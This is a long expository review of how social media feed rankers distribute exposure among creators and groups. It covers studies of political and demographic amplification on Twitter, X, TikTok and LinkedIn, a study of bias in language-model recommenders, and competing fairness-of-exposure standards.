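Companies usually treat a strong record as a mixture of real appeal and past advantage, and much of the research on the problem tries to remove the record's influence. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues argued for keeping it. They split each prediction into a baseline and an excess. The baseline is what one would expect anyway, given the viewer's habits, the post's record or the other candidates in the same session. The excess is how far this prediction exceeds the baseline. Each part gets its own weight in the value model:

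$$s(c) = \sum_j \left[ w_j^{r}\, p_j(c) + w_j^{i}\, \Delta_j(c) \right]$$

Here *p<sub>j</sub>* is the full prediction, including the baseline, and Δ<sub>j</sub> is the excess term. For example, one of Instagram's terms predicts whether the viewer will spend more than ten seconds on a post and compares that prediction with the 75th percentile of the candidates in that session. If that percentile is 0.30, a post with a prediction of 0.40 has an excess of 0.10, and a post with 0.28 has none.

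Two other terms compare the viewer's predicted time on a post with the average time that past viewers spent on it. If viewers spend an average of 20 seconds on a video and the system expects this viewer to spend 22, the video gets 88% of the maximum credit. A photo with an average of 4 seconds also gets 88% if the system expects this viewer to spend 6. The comparison therefore favours posts that this viewer is expected to spend more time on than others did, rather than posts that everyone spends a long time on.

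Chen and colleagues tested six terms that Instagram already used. For each term, they randomly assigned users to four groups, whose feeds used the full prediction, the excess, both, or neither. Each group received 3% of traffic, and the comparison covered one week. The table gives some of the changes relative to the group that used neither.

| Term | Outcome | Full prediction only | Excess only | Both |
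|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares outside Instagram | Such shares | +31.3% | +43.6% | +59.0% |
| Shares outside Instagram | Sessions | +0.047% | +0.067% | +0.088% |
| More than ten seconds on a post | Time in feed | +1.29% | +0.70% | +1.65% |
| Viewing time, most of the feed | Time in feed | +0.20% | +0.20% | +0.35% |
| Viewing time, most of the feed | Impressions | −0.10% | +0.77% | +0.64% |
| Viewing time, top of the feed | Sessions | −0.008% | +0.007% | +0.001% |

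Using both parts beat using either alone in 11 of the 13 comparisons that the researchers had chosen to judge, and both differences were statistically significant in seven of the 13. The exceptions are in the last two rows of the table. The difference in sessions was too small to distinguish from chance, but the excess alone did significantly better on impressions than both parts together.

The researchers did not retune the weights for the groups that used only one part. They had set the weight on the excess while the full prediction was also in the formula, which gave the combination an advantage. The experiment shows that neither part was redundant at Instagram's existing settings, but not that a retuned formula with only one part would do worse.

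The experiment also provides little evidence about creators, because it measured users' sessions, viewing time, impressions and shares rather than how exposure was divided among accounts or what happened to newcomers. The nearest evidence comes from the launch of the viewing-time term for most of the feed. Photos, multi-picture posts and shorter content moved up, and impressions outside Instagram's video viewer rose by 2.21%. Creators who make photos probably gained, but large accounts may have gained as much as small ones.

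Randomising users also doesn't test the feedback loop, because a creator's posts appear in all four groups and the likes from each would normally count towards the same record. In Music Lab, each world kept its own record, so early differences could grow.

New posts are also a problem for the method, because a post's average viewing time means little until enough people have seen it. Chen and colleagues note that rates based on a post's own record need a minimum number of impressions. One of the six terms avoids this by comparing a post with others of the same format and length, which is possible from the first view.

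### Creators respond to what the ranking rewards

Creators also learn from how their posts perform. Suppose a creator posts a joke that lands at rank 1 and an essay that lands at rank 5, and 10% of the users who examine either post like it. If users examine the post at rank *r* with probability 1/*r*, then over 1,000 sessions the joke gets 100 likes and the essay gets 20. Creators usually don't know the ranks their posts had, so this one is likely to conclude that the audience prefers jokes.

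Likes per view would show that the audience liked both posts equally. But the joke still got five times as much exposure, so a creator who wants followers or income has good reason to write more jokes. The ranking can therefore change what people post even if nobody misreads the numbers.

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, applies this reasoning to misinformation. Most experiments test whether a ranked feed changes its reader's beliefs, and their results differ. Changes to Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 US election had no measurable effect on several political attitudes over three months, while a later experiment on X found that its ranked feed shifted some opinions. Clementson argues that both kinds of study miss a slower effect, in which people learn from ranking which messages spread, and this gradually changes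 what everyone can read, including people whose own feeds are chronological.

Creators adapting to the ranking would explain how small effects on individual readers can coexist with a large effect on the whole platform. An experiment that gives some users a different feed can't detect the platform-wide effect, since both groups read posts by creators who have adapted to the same ranking. But Clementson's article is a commentary and doesn't measure the change in the supply of posts.

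There is better evidence that people adjust what they share to the response they get. Ceylan and Wood (2026) report in *From Likes to Trusts* that users quickly learn that attention-grabbing posts earn positive feedback, even when the posts are inaccurate. In their research, adding a reward for accuracy reduced misinformation while keeping users engaged. These findings concern reactions from other people, which ranking affects because it determines how many people see a post. They don't show how much of what creators post today is due to ranking.

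A chronological feed would also give creators an incentive to post often. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, made this argument in videos that Hutchinson (2026) summarised in *Instagram chief shares algorithm insights and posting tips*. Mosseri said that without ranking, the accounts that post most, which are mostly businesses and brands, would overrun the feed. He said people would then see less content overall, and the average creator would reach fewer of them.

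Mosseri has an interest in defending ranking and offered no figures, but the queue model and the early-2023 audit of Twitter both support his point about frequent posters. His claim about average reach is harder to check because it depends on how much less people would scroll if Instagram stopped ranking.

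## Differences in exposure between social and political groups

Measures of overall inequality don't show which groups get the exposure, so researchers have to compare groups directly. A gap in exposure alone doesn't show that the ranking caused it, because groups also differ in how often they post, what they write about and how many followers they have. Since outsiders can't inspect the ranker, the best evidence comes from comparing what similar people see with and without ranking.

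### Twitter's study of political parties

When Twitter began ranking its main feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological version. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. Most of the researchers worked at Twitter. They looked at tweets from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries, published between April and August 2020. For each set of tweets *T*, they calculated

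$$\text{amplification}(T) = \frac{\text{share of ranked-feed users who saw any tweet in } T}{\text{share of chronological-feed users who did}} - 1$$

An amplification of 0% means that both groups were equally likely to see the tweets, and 100% means that ranking doubled the chance.

Ranking increased the reach of every major party. In six of the seven countries, the largest mainstream party on the right gained more than its rival on the left. In Canada, ranking increased reach by 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In the UK, the increases were 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. The difference in Germany was not statistically significant. Parties on the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate ones.

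However, individual politicians' amplification had no significant association with their party. This is possible because the measure counts people rather than views. Suppose a party has two politicians, and each reaches 10 of 100 chronological users and 20 of 100 ranked users, an amplification of 100%. If the politicians reach the same 10 people in the chronological feed but different people in the ranked one, the party's reach grows from 10 to 40, an amplification of 300%. If they reach different people in the chronological feed but the same 20 in the ranked one, the party's reach stays at 20, an amplification of 0%. The party figures therefore don't mean that the ranker favoured each right-wing politician.

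The results for US news depended on which organisation rated the outlets. With one organisation's ratings, ranking amplified partisan sources more than centrist ones, and the partisan right slightly more than the partisan left. With another organisation's ratings, the main difference was that ranking amplified the partisan left less than the other categories.

Huszár and colleagues expect their figures to understate the effect of ranking, because people with chronological feeds still saw tweets that others had shared from ranked feeds. The study covers Twitter in 2020, two years before Elon Musk bought it.

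### Politics or posting style

The experiment doesn't explain why the right gained more. Huszár and colleagues suggested that parties might use Twitter differently. Efstratiou and colleagues examined this possibility using their paired ranked and chronological feeds from February 2023. They classified accounts by the politics of the participants who followed them. Right-leaning accounts gained exposure from ranking and left-leaning accounts lost it, whether the reader was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent.

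A language model also labeled more of the right-leaning accounts' tweets as stirring up conflict, on average 30%, compared with 22% for left-leaning accounts and 12% for neutral ones. Musk had replied to or retweeted 99 of the right-leaning accounts, about twice as many as expected if his attention had nothing to do with politics. An account he had interacted with gained about 1.5 more of the 376 participants than a similar account he hadn't.

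In a model of 2,667 accounts that adjusted for these differences, follower counts, verification and the use of links and images, right-leaning accounts no longer had an advantage over neutral ones, but left-leaning accounts still had a disadvantage. The results fit a ranker that rewarded conflict and closeness to Musk more than conservative politics as such. But Musk's attention was itself political, so adjusting for it may remove part of the political effect. He may also have replied to accounts whose posts were already spreading.

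### How a topic preference becomes a group gap

A ranker can disadvantage a group without any information about who belongs to it. Suppose 15% of posts by the youngest adults are about news, compared with 49% of posts by people over 65, which are roughly the shares in a sample of X posts described below. Suppose also that the ranker selects 20% of news posts and 5% of other posts, whoever wrote them.

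- For the youngest adults, it selects 15 × 0.20 = 3 news posts and 85 × 0.05 = 4.25 others, about 7 in total.
- For people over 65, it selects 49 × 0.20 = 9.8 news posts and 51 × 0.05 = 2.55 others, about 12 in total.

An older author's post is 70% more likely to appear than a younger author's. The ranker does not use age as an input, so removing age would not close this gap. The gap can then grow, because selected posts collect likes that raise their authors' later scores.

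Researchers can detect this mechanism by comparing posts on the same topic. Among news posts, both age groups have a 20% chance of selection, so the gap disappears. If a gap remains in such a comparison, either the ranker treats the groups differently or their posts differ in some way that the researchers didn't measure. Whether a gap that comes entirely from topic is unfair depends on which qualities should earn a post exposure.

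### Feeds ranked by language models

Platforms are starting to use language models to judge posts, which makes content preferences more important. X has begun building its Grok model into its recommendations. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system*, LinkedIn uses a language model's numerical summaries of text to choose posts from people a user doesn't follow.

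*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* tests how large language models choose which posts to recommend. It uses 10,000 posts from X by 1,000 Americans who reported their age, race, politics and other characteristics in a survey, so the researchers did not have to infer these from the text the models were ranking. They split the posts into 100 sets of 100 and asked GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick ten from each set. They varied the instructions and how much information the models received about each post.

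When the models had only the text, they preferred longer, more negative and more opinionated posts. With the neutral instruction to rank the posts, the share of posts about news and social issues was 27.6 percentage points higher among the selected posts than among the rest. The table gives the same kind of difference for groups of authors, averaged over the models and instructions.

| Authors | Share of selected posts minus share of the rest |
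|---|---|
| Aged 65 and over | +3.5 points |
| Aged 25–34 | −2.7 points |
| Left | +3.8 points |
| Centre | −4.9 points |
| Centre-right | −2.4 points |
| Right | +2.6 points |

Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o Mini all selected Black authors less often, by 1.6 to 2.7 points. Claude and Gemini favoured men, while GPT-4o Mini mildly favoured women. The gender gap also depended on the instruction. Men had no advantage on average when the researchers asked for posts likely to go viral, but their share was 11.5 points higher among the selected posts when the instruction was to pick posts that would provoke debate.

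Differences in content explained part of these gaps. Of 78 statistically significant links between selection and a demographic group, 25 lost significance after the researchers adjusted for topic, length, tone and similar features, and the typical link shrank by a third. The remaining gaps may reflect unmeasured features of language. The models showed little sign of being able to reliably infer authors' demographic groups. Claude identified only 17% of Black authors from a single post. But a model may use information in ranking that it can't report when asked.

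Showing the models like and follower counts generally widened the gaps, as expected if past attention was already unequal. Adding the authors' actual demographics then changed little. When the models were told to find engaging posts, the text accounted for 29% of the total skew and the engagement and account data for 58%. That instruction is probably the closest to how most feeds work now.

The experiment had no personalisation or user feedback, and some groups were very small (only 17 authors were Asian). Newer models may also have different preferences. The experiment is better evidence for how a gap arises than for which groups would lose exposure on a real platform.

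### Race and Twitter's timeline

Twitter did not normally record its users' race. Belli, Yee and colleagues (2022), in *County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline*, therefore compared US counties, whose racial composition is public. They assigned tens of millions of people who tweeted in the first nine days of September 2021 to the counties where they usually logged in. For each person, they calculated

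$$\text{normalised impressions} = \frac{\text{unique impressions in the ranked feed}}{(1 + \text{tweets}) \times (1 + \text{followers})}$$

They called a user amplified if this number was above the US median, then tested whether the share of amplified users in a county varied with its racial composition. With counties weighted by their number of Twitter users, the share of amplified users was about 1.5 percentage points lower in a county with 10 points more white residents, and about 0.5 points higher in a county with 10 points more Black residents. The white share of residents explained about 10% of the variation between counties, and the Black share less than 1%.

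Belli and colleagues' data show a small positive link with the Black population. They describe the link as not significant, but the 95% confidence interval they report for the coefficient, 0.03 to 0.07, excludes zero.

Neither result shows how the ranking treated Black or white authors. In a county with many Black residents and many amplified users, all of the amplified users could be white. The researchers also didn't adjust for whether a county was urban or rural, which could affect both its racial mix and what people tweet about. Dividing by followers removes any gap in follower counts from the comparison, including one that earlier rankings may have helped to create.

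### Estimating group gaps without asking people

A platform can survey its users, but few may answer. At LinkedIn, only about 6% of US members had reported their race, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S*, described how the company estimates probabilities from surnames and locations instead. If *s* is a surname, *g* a postal area and *r* a racial or ethnic group, then

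$$P(r \mid s, g) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} P(r' \mid s)\,P(g \mid r')}$$

LinkedIn uses census tables to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each racial or ethnic group, based on their surname and postal area. In one example, a person called Diaz in a particular Californian postal area has an 81% chance of being Hispanic and a 13% chance of being white. LinkedIn encrypts these probabilities, keeps only group totals and never assigns anyone a race.

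Uncertain group labels make exposure gaps look smaller. Suppose creators in group A get an average exposure of 100 and those in group B get 60. Half of the creators have surnames that give them an 80% chance of being in A, and the other half have a 20% chance. The first half averages 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92, and the second half averages 68. Weighting each creator's exposure by their chance of being in each group gives averages of 87.2 for A and 72.8 for B, so the estimated gap is 14.4 instead of 40.

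Dividing the difference in exposure between the two halves (24) by the difference in their chance of being in A (0.6) recovers the true gap of 40. This works only if surname and location affect exposure solely through group membership, which is doubtful for location. The probabilities also contain errors. The formula assumes that surnames are spread evenly across places within a group, but Badrinarayanan and colleagues note that the surname Kim is more common among Asian Americans in Los Angeles's Koreatown.

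### Does less inequality mean smaller group gaps?

A platform without group data could track overall inequality instead and hope that gaps between groups rise and fall with it. Ghosh and colleagues explained why this may not work, using an example in which six people divide 200 units of a resource such as engagement. Persons 1 to 3 belong to group A and persons 4 to 6 to group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Average in A | Average in B | Gini coefficient |
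|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10, 20, 30 | 40, 50, 50 | 20 | 46.7 | 0.25 |
| Persons 1 and 6 swap | 50, 20, 30 | 40, 50, 10 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0.25 |
| Transfers within groups only | 20, 20, 20 | 45, 50, 45 | 20 | 46.7 | 0.21 |

The swap closes the gap between the groups without changing overall inequality. The transfers reduce overall inequality and leave the gap as it was.

One study matched Twitter accounts to US voter records and followed 174,600 authors through 2021. For each day, it calculated the Gini coefficient and top 1% share of likes and retweets, along with the average for each gender, race, age group and political affiliation. Days with more overall inequality also tended to have larger average gaps between groups, with rank correlations of up to 0.61 for single characteristics and up to 0.78 for combinations of two, such as race and gender.

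The correlations were weaker for a measure that compares the worst-off group with the best-off one, so a platform that tracks only overall inequality could miss a group that is far behind. There was no significant correlation for political affiliation alone.

Ghosh and colleagues recommend inequality measures as a possible stand-in for measures of group gaps when demographic data are unavailable. But their evidence comes from differences between days, not from changes to the ranking. One viral post raises both overall inequality and the average for its author's groups, so inequality and group gaps could move together even if the ranking stayed the same. Their measure of average gaps also grows when everyone gets more engagement. An experiment that changed the ranking and measured both inequality and group gaps would be a better test.

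### When engagement and audiences differ

Ghosh and colleagues argue for measuring engagement instead of impressions. They reason that engagement reflects users' judgment, so a platform couldn't improve its score just by showing more weak posts from a disadvantaged group. But engagement can differ between groups that get the same exposure.

*Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* tracked hourly views and reactions on 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts for most of April 2026. Videos from anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian accounts got more reactions per view than videos from the opposing sides, but views per follower did not differ significantly between the sides. A researcher with only like counts might have concluded that TikTok was showing one side's videos more.

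The same data can also produce a false gap in reach. Only 25 accounts posted on the Israel–Palestine topic, and hourly records of the same video are nearly identical. Treating each record as a separate observation makes the gap in views between the two sides appear highly significant, with a p-value below 10<sup>−140</sup>. When the researchers assigned the accounts to sides at random, so that no real difference could exist, a test that treated each hourly record as separate still found a significant gap 95% of the time, compared with 4% for a test that used one value per account.

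The typical pro-Palestinian account also had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israel one and posted mostly in Arabic. Larger accounts tend to get fewer views per follower, which could look like suppression. The researchers adjusted for account size and the age of each video, and separately compared only English-language videos. They found no significant gap in reach either way. But with so few accounts, they could rule out only large gaps, such as an account from one side having greater reach than an account from the other about three times out of four.

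Total views also can't show what TikTok recommends to a particular kind of user. The audit *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) studied this with automated accounts, so its finding is compatible with the lack of a gap in 2026.

### Gender on LinkedIn, YouTube and TikTok

In November 2025, women on LinkedIn began testing whether they would get more exposure as men. Fortune (2025) reported that one woman changed her name for 24 hours and got 818% more impressions than in the previous seven days. But GlobeSt (2026) described a Black writer whose reach fell when she posed as a white man and fell further when she posed as a Black man. Many other users saw no change.

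One person's before-and-after comparison is weak evidence of bias because posts vary so much. Even identical posts got very different exposure on Bluesky's custom feeds. In Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn’s algorithm promote male profiles over female?*, LinkedIn likewise said that differences between a user's own posts don't automatically imply bias. A convincing test would need many people to post the same texts under randomly assigned names.

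Even if LinkedIn's ranker ignores gender, as the company maintains, it can still learn bias from users who don't. Suppose viewers like a man's post 10% of the time and an identical post by a woman 8% of the time. A ranker that predicts likes accurately will put the man's post first. Under the 1/*r* curve, the woman's post then gets half the exposure of the man's and 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of its likes, so a 20% difference in like rate becomes a 60% difference in likes. Carol Kulik, a management researcher quoted in The Washington Post's *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men*, expects the system to be sensitive to gendered language as well, since business language is "very male".

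Outside research on other platforms has found gaps of different sizes. *The Gender Gap in Science Communication on TikTok and YouTube* (2025) found that male science communicators had more reach and views than female ones on YouTube, with a smaller gap on TikTok. The researchers inferred gender from names, which works less well for pseudonyms and non-Anglo names. The comparison also can't separate the effect of each platform's ranking from differences in who uses it and what they choose to watch.

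## What would count as a fair share of exposure

Whether a gap in exposure is unfair depends on the standard used, and researchers have proposed several that contradict each other. Most come from work on search engines and job sites. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) uses a small example that makes the standards easy to compare.

A job site ranks six applicants for a software engineering job. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A score of 0.77 means that 77% of employers would find the applicant relevant. If the site sorts by relevance, the men take the first three ranks. Under the logarithmic curve, the men then get an average exposure of 0.71 per search and the women get 0.39. The women's average relevance is about 4% lower than the men's, but their average exposure is 45% lower.

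The table compares sorting with three standards that Singh and Joachims defined for groups. Clicks are the average chance that an employer examines an applicant and finds them relevant. In the last three rows, the members of each group share its exposure equally.

| Standard | Men's exposure | Women's exposure | Men's clicks | Women's clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (sort by relevance) | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
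| Equal exposure for groups | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Exposure proportional to relevance | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Engagement proportional to relevance | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

The six ranks always provide the same total exposure, so any exposure the women gain comes from the men. No fixed order meets any of the three standards, because the group at rank 1 always gets more than its share. To meet one, the site has to vary the order between searches.

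### Equal exposure for groups

The simplest standard gives two groups, *A* and *B*, the same average exposure per member. If *E<sub>i</sub>* is the exposure of person *i*, then

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} E_i = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} E_i$$

This standard doesn't use relevance, so biased relevance scores can't distort it. That matters in the example because, as Singh and Joachims note, the men's lead of 0.03 could come entirely from 3% of employers being biased against women.

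The main weakness of equal exposure is that it ignores relevance. When Singh and Joachims lower the women's scores to 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 and raise the men's slightly, the standard still requires the same ranking, so roughly every second applicant is unsuitable. Equal exposure now reduces the usual measure of ranking quality by about a fifth, compared with only 0.4% under the original scores.

Defenders can reply that a standard doesn't have to fit every case. Singh and Joachims expect a book in a library to have a weaker claim to exposure than a job seeker. Equal exposure is easiest to defend when there is reason to think the groups are about equally good and the scores are unreliable.

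### Exposure in proportion to relevance

The second standard lets exposure differ between groups, but only as much as relevance does. If *E<sub>A</sub>* is the average exposure in group *A* and *R<sub>A</sub>* its average relevance,

$$\frac{E_A}{R_A} = \frac{E_B}{R_B}$$

In the example, the rule allows the men 4% more exposure than the women, instead of 82% more. One reason for the rule is that small differences in quality shouldn't become large differences in opportunity. Another is that people treat results as a sample of the world. For example, someone who searches for pictures of chief executives may expect the share of women in the results to match the share among actual chief executives.

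Sometimes no ranking can make exposure proportional to relevance. With three applicants in each group, a group that takes the top three ranks gets only 1.8 times the average exposure of the other, even if its members are 40 times as relevant. Larger differences in exposure are possible in a longer list that includes other candidates, so this limit should matter less in feeds.

A stronger objection to proportional exposure, raised by Saito and Joachims (2022) in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, is that nobody has justified a linear link between merit and exposure. If one post has a relevance of 0.9 and another 0.3, proportional exposure gives the first three times as much. Making exposure proportional to the square of relevance would give it nine times as much, and there is no obvious reason to prefer either rule. The choice hardly matters in the job example, where squaring changes the averages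 only from 0.56 and 0.54 to 0.57 and 0.53, but it matters more in a feed, where relevance varies widely.

### Engagement in proportion to relevance

Applicants want interviews more than they want to be looked at. The third standard therefore compares clicks. If *C<sub>A</sub>* is the average click rate in group *A*,

$$\frac{C_A}{R_A} = \frac{C_B}{R_B}$$

This standard is closer to the first than to the second, though it sounds like a stricter version of the second. Under the position-based model, a person's click rate is exposure times relevance, so dividing it by relevance leaves only exposure. The rule therefore requires individuals to get equal exposure, whatever their merit. Singh and Joachims acknowledge that the rule may make no sense for individuals unless the site ranks at random. For groups with similar members, it gives almost the same result as equal exposure, which is why two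 rows of the table match.

A rule based on each group's share of clicks differs from equal exposure when a group's members vary a lot. The group can reach its share with less exposure if the site shows mainly its strongest members. Its weaker members then get little exposure, and this doesn't show in the group average.

### A share that nobody would swap

Saito and Joachims avoid linking exposure to merit. They start from a problem that proportional exposure has when users want different things. In a hiring example, two employers each look only at the top-ranked applicant. Applicant A suits the first employer with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.5. Applicant B suits them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.4.

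A's scores sum to 1.3 and B's to 0.7, so proportional exposure gives A 1.3 of the two top places. The best way to do this is to put A on top for the first employer every time and for the second 30% of the time. B is on top for the second employer the other 70% of the time and expects 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 matches. If the site tossed a coin for each employer, B would expect 0.35, so a standard meant to protect B leaves B worse off than chance.

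Saito and Joachims propose two conditions instead. The first is envy-freeness, under which nobody would do better with someone else's places in the rankings. If *E<sub>u,i</sub>* is the exposure of person *i* to user *u*, and *ρ<sub>u,i</sub>* is their relevance to that user, then for every pair *i* and *j*

$$\sum_u E_{u,i}\,\rho_{u,i} \;\ge\; \sum_u E_{u,j}\,\rho_{u,i}$$

The second condition is that nobody should do worse than under a random order, and at least one should do better. Always showing A to the first employer and B to the second meets both conditions. A expects 0.8 matches and B expects 0.4, compared with 0.65 and 0.35 under a random order, and neither would want to swap.

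The conditions work here because the employers differ. Each of the six applicants in the first example has the same score in every search, so each would want the places of anyone with more exposure. Envy-freeness then requires equal exposure for all six, even if one suited 80% of employers and another 1%, and no ranking that meets this requirement can improve on a random order. Feeds are closer to the two-employer case because users' tastes differ a great deal, but posts on the same topic for the same audience are closer to the six applicants.

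### Fair shares over many rankings

A group average can hide large gaps between individuals. The men's average of 0.56 could come from one man with nearly all the exposure that the other two lack. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, apply proportionality to each person and add up the results over a series of rankings. If *a<sub>i</sub><sup>l</sup>* is the attention that person *i* gets in ranking *l*, and *r<sub>i</sub><sup>l</sup>* is their relevance in it, the standard requires for every pair *i* and *j*

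$$\frac{\sum_l a_i^l}{\sum_l r_i^l} = \frac{\sum_l a_j^l}{\sum_l r_j^l}$$

Over 1,000 searches, sorting by relevance gets the first applicant examined 1,000 times and the last 356 times. Under equity of attention, they are examined 569 and 533 times. Biega and colleagues take the idea from theories of distributive justice in which rewards should match contributions, and they use relevance as a stand-in for worthiness. Adding up attention over time makes the standard achievable, because later rankings can make up for one that gives someone too little.

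The main problem with making up for lost exposure in other rankings is that the new exposure could come from the wrong audience, as Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020) warn in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*. A programmer who got too little attention from software companies might be given more in searches for accountants. On a feed, a chess creator could receive the missing exposure from football fans. Biega and colleagues limit this by setting a minimum quality for every ranking, but the minimum protects users and doesn't guarantee that the compensation is worth having.

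A creator's fair share also depends on how the platform adds up relevance. If it totals relevance over all of a creator's posts, those who post more have a claim to more exposure. Biega and colleagues note that bigger organisations would gain from this, and say that whether it is fair is a policy question.

All these standards cover only posts the system has already selected, which on X would leave out nearly everything the platform considers for a user. A creator whose posts never become candidates has no relevance score in any ranking, so the formula gives them no claim to exposure.

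### Equal exposure for equal relevance

Diaz and colleagues judge each information need separately. Their principle is that items with the same grade of relevance should have the same expected exposure. The expectation is over the orders that the system might show, so it can hold even though each user sees one order. If the items of one grade would fill ranks *m* to *n* in a perfect ranking, each of them should get the average of the position curve over those ranks:

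$$E^* = \frac{1}{n-m+1}\sum_{r=m}^{n} v(r)$$

A fixed order always violates the principle when several items share a grade, because one of them has to come first. Diaz and colleagues measure the violation by the sum of the squared differences between actual and target exposure. If all six applicants have the same grade, each has a target exposure of 0.55. Sorting by relevance then scores 0.29, and a random order scores 0.

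The result depends on how finely the site grades people. With a cut between 0.78 and 0.77, the men and women fall into different grades and their exposure targets become 0.71 and 0.39, which is the gap that Singh and Joachims set out to question. If every hundredth is its own grade, the principle amounts to sorting by score. Diaz and colleagues note that if low grades go disproportionately to an underrepresented group, the group will get too little exposure, and they suggest a different target for such cases.

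The best argument for broad grades is that small differences in relevance can rarely be measured. A site would need more than 13,000 examinations of each applicant to distinguish a rate of 78% from one of 77% at the usual level of confidence. Few posts in a feed have a like rate known that precisely, so treating near-equals as equal may be more honest than sorting them.

### Targets that depend on what creators need

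All the standards so far assume that everyone wants the same thing from a ranking. Tu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Equity vs. Equality*, argue that a well-known brand may care mostly about sales while a new one needs to be seen. They let each provider put its own value on an examination, *a<sub>i</sub>*, and on a sale, *b<sub>i</sub>*. For a provider with exposure *E<sub>i</sub>* and relevance *ρ<sub>i</sub>*, the gain is

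$$G_i = E_i\,(a_i + b_i\,\rho_i)$$

Each provider also has a target, *y<sub>i</sub>*, and the ranking is fair if *G<sub>i</sub>*/*y<sub>i</sub>* is the same for all providers. Suppose the first job applicant, with a relevance of 0.80, values only interest from employers, while the last is new to the field and values every examination equally, whether or not it leads to interest. The first gains 0.80 per examination and the last gains 1, so if their targets are equal, the first needs 1.25 times as much exposure as the last. If all providers value only examination (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) and each one's target is its relevance, fair exposure is again proportional to relevance.

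Biega and colleagues and Tu and colleagues both call their standard "equity", but Biega and colleagues mean reward according to merit, while Tu and colleagues mean resources according to need. Under the need standard, someone has to decide what each provider needs. Doubling a provider's target doubles its claim, so every provider has a reason to overstate its needs. Tu and colleagues would let the platform and its providers negotiate the targets. They suggest that this could protect disadvantaged sellers, but also that merchants who pay higher promotional fees could expect more in return, which comes close to selling exposure. They had no real data on needs for their experiments and drew the values at random.

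*Beyond Exposure* (2026) proposes similar earnings for similar relevance. This goal suits a marketplace better than a feed, because most feed creators earn nothing.

### Judging rankings that fall short

Real rankings never meet a standard exactly, so platforms also need a way to decide which of two imperfect rankings is fairer. For example, one method for ranking the six applicants might always put the last applicant at the bottom and shuffle the other five, giving the last applicant an average exposure of 0.36 and the others 0.59 each. Another might always put the first applicant at the top and shuffle the rest, giving the first applicant 1.00 and the others 0.46 each. Someone who wants to raise the lowest exposure would choose the second method, while someone who wants to limit the highest would choose the first.

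Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, found that this choice often matters in practice. They compared fairness methods on three real datasets using a family of inequality measures with an adjustable setting. When they shifted the setting's emphasis from underexposed providers to highly exposed ones, the order of the methods frequently reversed. Two methods could also have similar total unfairness when one left gaps between groups and the other concentrated exposure within them.

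### Reach as a political resource

For political speech, one argument for sharing out exposure doesn't depend on merit. Brown (2026), in *Democracy Needs Reach*, starts from the philosopher Niko Kolodny's view that democratic citizens should have an equal opportunity to influence political decisions. Equal votes are not enough, because someone with far more money or free time can sway other people's votes. Brown argues that reach, the capacity to be heard, is another such resource, and that platforms distribute it unequally.

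Some of the inequality has little to do with what people say. A platform's owner can boost his own posts, as Musk did at X, and others can pay for promotion. Building a following takes time and know-how that not everyone has. Brown adds that attention goes disproportionately to people who already have it, citing Zhu and Lerman's figures for Twitter.

Brown adapts a principle from the philosopher John Rawls to argue that two people with the same ambition to spread their political views, and the same talent for it, should have the same chance of an audience. Someone is talented in this sense if people would want to pay attention to them. A platform can't observe this for someone whom hardly anyone has seen, so Brown proposes a "charity principle", under which platforms shouldn't assume that people with little reach deserve so little. He accepts that this will sometimes amplify people whose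 low reach is fair, but thinks it is worse for democracy to leave others with unfairly low reach.

Brown limits the argument to politics and draws on the legal scholar Erin Miller to explain why. Miller's *Amplified Speech* argues that free-speech law should consider audience size. A small audience is enough for self-respect or friendship, and a larger one adds less and less. But political influence is competitive, so a person's reach is worth less when opponents have much more.

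### A guaranteed minimum

Brown proposes a recommendation floor, which would guarantee every verified account a minimum number of recommended impressions for a limited number of political posts. In his hypothetical example, the median user's political posts get fewer than 500 impressions a week in total, and a floor of 500 impressions for each of up to ten posts would raise that to 5,000. Verification would limit each person to one account. The platform would choose the audience by interest and location, so a post in favour of bike lanes in Tokyo would go to people in Tokyo who follow local politics. Posts that break the platform's rules would not qualify.

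Unlike equal exposure, a minimum level of exposure allows any amount of inequality above it. It comes closer to what Li and colleagues call max-min fairness, which puts the worst-off first. Brown also considers a maximum reach for political posts, but this could stop a video of police violence from spreading. Giving disadvantaged groups extra reach would require platforms to collect sensitive data, and people could lie about their identity.

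Brown answers three objections. The first is that platforms are private property, so their owners may exclude or demote whomever they like, as a shopping mall can. He replies that owners' rights depend on what a place is for. A café owner can't turn people away because of their race, although a private host can. Large platforms, he argues, now serve as places of public debate. Critics say that people can speak elsewhere, but Brown thinks a blog that nobody visits is no substitute for a large platform, just as a deserted park is no substitute for the town square.

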